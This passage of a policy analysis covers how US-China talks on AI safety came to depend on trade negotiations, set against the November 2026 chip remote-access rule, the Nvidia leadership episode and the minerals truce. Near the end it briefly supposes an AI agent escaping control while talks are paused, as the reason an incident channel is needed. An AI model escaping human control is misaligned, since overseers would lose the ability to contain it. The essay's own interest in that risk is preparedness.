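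These cases suggest that Beijing suspends talks when it thinks Washington wants them more than Beijing does. If Chinese leaders came to see the AI dialogue that way, the next large arms sale to Taiwan could end it. The link to trade gives the dialogue some protection, because Beijing would have to drop AI from meetings it wanted to keep holding.

### Chips and minerals

Linkage is harder to see than suspension because a government can ask for a concession in private. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the trade truce depends on a tacit bargain of this kind, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing to American buyers.

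American officials said before the Shenzhen summit that export controls were not up for negotiation, although they had suspended one after trade talks a year earlier. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any subsidiary at least half owned by them. Liu (2025) reported in *Beijing’s anger at ‘extremely malicious’ US move to ramp up pressure* that the change could affect tens of thousands of companies. China replied in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments suspended their measures under the truce.

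The department suspended its rule "in the wake of U.S. trade negotiations with China" (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The suspension and the truce were both due to end on 10 November 2026. Whatever American officials say, Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that pressure through minerals can get a chip rule suspended.

Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China is now worth less as a concession. Bessent said after Shenzhen that there had been "a paucity of orders" from China, Reuters reported. He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips, and said its chipmakers were probably many years behind. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

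Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be a more valuable offer. Trump suggested to Fox News that he might allow their sale in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. That is too far off to secure Chinese cooperation on AI safety now.

American officials wanted the AI talks to cover their complaint about distillation by Chinese developers, but not export controls. Beijing could fairly object that both subjects concern Chinese access to American technology, and that Washington had excluded only the one on which it would be asked to change its own policy.

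Daniel Remler, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials would "certainly" bring up the chip controls in Shenzhen. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's readout, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Chinese officials may have raised them in private. There is still no public evidence that either side has offered or refused cooperation on AI safety because of chips.

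### November 2026, day by day

In the three weeks before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had several reasons to call it off.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October | The New York Times reports American suspicions about a business contact of Nvidia's chief executive |
| 3 November | Democrats win control of both chambers of Congress |
| 6 November | Bessent and Greer speak to He Lifeng by video |
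| 10 November | The truce reaches its original expiry date; the extension to 10 January takes effect |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
| 13 November | The Board of Trade holds its first meeting, by video |
| 15 November | The United States and nine partners sign the San Francisco Declaration |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department announces its rule on remote access to chips |
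| 17 November | China threatens countermeasures |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang |
| 24 November | China extends its pause on a minerals export ban |
| 30 November | American agencies warn companies about new Chinese decrees |

The trade truce caused the least trouble, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in September to extend it. On 10 November China continued its suspension of a 24 percent tariff on American goods and kept a 10 percent tariff, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*. The US Supreme Court had struck down emergency tariffs, and Washington wanted to replace them with new ones under Section 301, a law on unfair trade practices. Beijing warned that it might respond to the new tariffs.

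In the 6 November call, Greer asked China for "concrete actions" on farm purchases, rare earths and other minerals. Each government therefore went to Shenzhen believing that the other had not kept its side of the bargain.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang had been the most influential corporate voice against strict chip controls, and his lobbying helped reverse a ban on sales to China in 2025, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). On 29 October, The New York Times reported on his connection to Alice Huang (no relation), who was an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Bessent wanted to blacklist. The newspaper reported that American officials had concluded she was passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry denied this.

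Trade and security disputes have affected both the content of US-China talks on AI and the prospects for holding them. When the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on China's AI sector, while US officials raised concerns about China's misuse of the technology. That July, China suspended separate talks on arms control and nonproliferation in response to US arms sales to Taiwan. Disputes did not prevent all agreement, however. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

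Nobody has proved the spying claim. HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026) says that on the day Jensen Huang resigned, the attorney general said the Justice Department had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy, and CNN reported that officials disagreed about the evidence. It also cites a New York Times report, which Reuters could not confirm, that Rubio briefed Trump about the suspicions in May on the flight to Beijing. If that report is right, Trump agreed to hold AI talks with China within days of hearing about a suspected Chinese operation against America's most important chip company.

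So the suspicion may have affected policy less than its publication, which shook the markets and strengthened those who wanted tighter controls. VOA reported that Trump said he would not raise the affair with Xi but expected Xi to do so. Bessent later said it had not come up in the leaders' meeting. His remark covers only that meeting, so Bessent may still have raised the affair in his own meetings, as the Los Angeles Times reported he had planned to.

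The United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect the supply chains behind AI from theft, smuggling and economic coercion. The other nine are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025.

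The declaration does not mention China by name, but it refers to "hostile actors" who acquire sensitive technology, as Tseng reported for The Epoch Times. China's foreign ministry responded that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" on AI. The State Department proposed five working groups to carry out the declaration, including one on AI security and resilience. Neither government has named a standing working group for the US-China dialogue.

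Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented time on them in other countries' data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that renting abroad was on course to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. A new US rule on remote access requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States gives companies with headquarters or parents in China access to more than a set amount of computing power.

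The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. The department announced this requirement the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration.

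Washington presented the rule as closing a loophole, which would leave the tacit bargain with Beijing intact. The Commerce Department claims that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That claim is hard to accept, and the restriction was new to a Chinese company that had been renting chips openly in Malaysia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and had supported a bill that would let it regulate such services.

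China's commerce ministry agreed with that company. It said on 17 November that the rule ran counter to the leaders' understandings, and threatened countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. It also called for consultation. The next day Xi met Trump at the airport, an honour he had given no other leader since taking office.

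After the summit, on 22 November, Trump said he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day, according to Orton (2026), *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. On 24 November China extended its pause on a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The pause was due to end three days later and was extended to 27 January, according to The Straits Times (2026), *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. Beijing could have retaliated without announcing anything by letting the pause lapse.

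### The same calendar and the same officials

The governments scheduled their next AI exchange for the month of the APEC summit, so officials had to discuss AI while also dealing with the chip rule and the minerals deadline. The weeks after Miami look just as busy. By the end of the year, Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese overcapacity that could lead to new tariffs. The truce ends on 10 January, and the minerals pause ends on 27 January.

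Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the department refuses many of those licences, Chinese companies will lose capacity they now use, and Beijing will have a stronger reason to retaliate than it had in November.

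The American advisory of 30 November points to a related conflict. According to Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches*, Decree 835, which China issued in April, lets the authorities act against companies and people who help carry out foreign measures that Beijing considers improper. Those measures can include export controls. A company that cut off a Chinese customer to obey the remote-access rule might therefore face penalties in China. Even one such case before mid-December could easily come up when the presidents meet in Miami.

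When the same officials handle both the disputes and the AI talks, a negotiator may have been involved in a measure that angered the other side. The Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, but its announcement described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to WilmerHale. Bessent's department therefore helped write the rule that most angered Beijing, days before he was due to discuss AI safety with He Lifeng. Bessent also sat beside Trump at the meeting with Xi.

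Bessent cannot issue a chip licence, but in November he got a chip rule written over the objections of the department in charge, helped by the scandal. Chinese negotiators may now expect him to be able to soften the rule too, which would encourage them to raise chips with him in talks about AI risk.

The Chinese side has the same overlap, since one commerce ministry official could work on both retaliation and the incident channel. The ministry said in September that it would handle the follow-up to the first AI exchange through the trade consultations, and on 17 November it threatened countermeasures.

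### Why the summit went ahead

Analysts who spoke to AFP before the summit expected it to go ahead despite the Nvidia scandal. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore thought the scandal would not affect the leaders' personal relationship, The Straits Times reported. The summit did go ahead, but several explanations for this are unrelated to the value of AI talks.

The November rule was a provocation, but a milder test than it first appeared. Both presidents needed a calm meeting. Trump had just lost Congress. Xi was hosting APEC and faces a Party congress in 2027, and his anti-corruption investigators were still removing senior officials. Washington had also softened the rule's effect. Chinese companies can still use data centres inside the United States, content recommendation systems are exempt, and existing providers have three months to apply for licences. Trump had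 also put off tougher chip limits, according to American media reports cited by CNA.

Beijing could also blame the rule on Trump's officials rather than on Trump. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was being patient while Washington decided, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Trump's support for Huang "a huge victory" for China because it showed that the president still believed in selling chips there. Wilder thought Beijing had probably already planned the minerals extension but might have announced it early to send Trump a message.

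Divisions in Washington may help the AI talks less than they help the truce. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that the chance of AI safety talks had probably narrowed since the scandal, because Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". Xi can wait for Trump to overrule US officials on tariffs, but officials from each country have to describe how it tests its models, and they need to be sure that their superiors will let them share that information.

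Zhao Minghao of Fudan University believes that Beijing is deliberately keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, while retaining the option to escalate if Washington goes further. The evidence from November fits his account. It is weaker evidence that Beijing would also protect the AI dialogue, because nobody has reported a separate AI session in Shenzhen that a dispute could have stopped. The summit that went ahead was about trade and the general relationship, though the leaders also discussed AI.

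### Whether to keep AI tied to trade

The case for tying AI to trade is that trade officials have to keep meeting. By early December, this arrangement had brought AI into three leaders' meetings in seven months, with a fourth expected. Without the trade talks, someone would have had to persuade both governments to hold each meeting about AI alone, which nobody managed to do after Geneva.

The argument against tying the AI talks to the trade talks is that disputes over tariffs, chips and minerals are far more frequent than disputes over Taiwan or stray balloons. If the trade talks break down, the AI talks will probably stop too. Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* quotes the analyst Einar Tangen, who called the September extension "a temporary sandbag holding back a structural flood". William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation from both sides once the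 new Congress meets in January.

Earlier trade disputes give some idea of how long such a breakdown might last.

| American action | Chinese response | What happened to the trade talks |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff increase, May 2019 | Higher tariffs | Leaders agreed to resume seven weeks later |
| Warning against using Chinese AI chips, May 2025 | A complaint that it undermined that month's trade deal | Ministers met in London in June |
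| Restrictions on subsidiaries, September 2025 | Controls on rare earths | Leaders met a month later |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | A threat of countermeasures | Leaders met three days later |

China complained in 2025 that the American guidance on chips was discriminatory, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. Each of these disputes interrupted trade talks for weeks at most, whereas the military channels that China closed in 2022 took 17 to 25 months to reopen. Trade talks probably restart sooner because both governments lose money while the talks are stopped.

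The Pelosi visit stopped the defence policy talks for 17 months. If one security crisis every two years stopped stand-alone AI talks for as long, they would lose 17 months in every two years. If AI talks were instead tied to trade talks, and two tariff quarrels a year each stopped those talks for six weeks, they would lose about five and a half months over the same period. Tying AI to trade would lose more time only if the average tariff quarrel stopped the talks for more than about four months.

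These numbers overstate the benefit of linking AI talks to trade. They are based on the assumption that officials discuss AI whenever they meet about trade, but the Chinese summary of the 6 November call does not mention AI. They also come from a few cases in years when both governments wanted a deal. The climate talks, which had no link to trade, resumed after three months, so a stand-alone channel can recover quickly when the presidents want it to.

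On this evidence, discussing AI at trade meetings protects the AI talks fairly well from cancellation but does little to prevent neglect. Beijing and Washington have not suspended trade meetings for long since 2018, but they can hold one after another and give AI only ten minutes at each. Engineers need more time than that to write a text, though it may be enough for ministers to approve one.

The arrangement is riskiest for the incident channel, because six weeks of silence would be a serious problem if an AI agent escaped during that time. The governments could leave policy talks with Bessent and He Lifeng and assign the incident channel to duty officers with standing orders to answer during any dispute.

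American and Chinese leaders may soon have to decide whether their AI experts should keep meeting if tariffs rise. If the trade truce lapses on 10 January, the experts could not meet that month unless their leaders had told them beforehand to go ahead despite a tariff increase.
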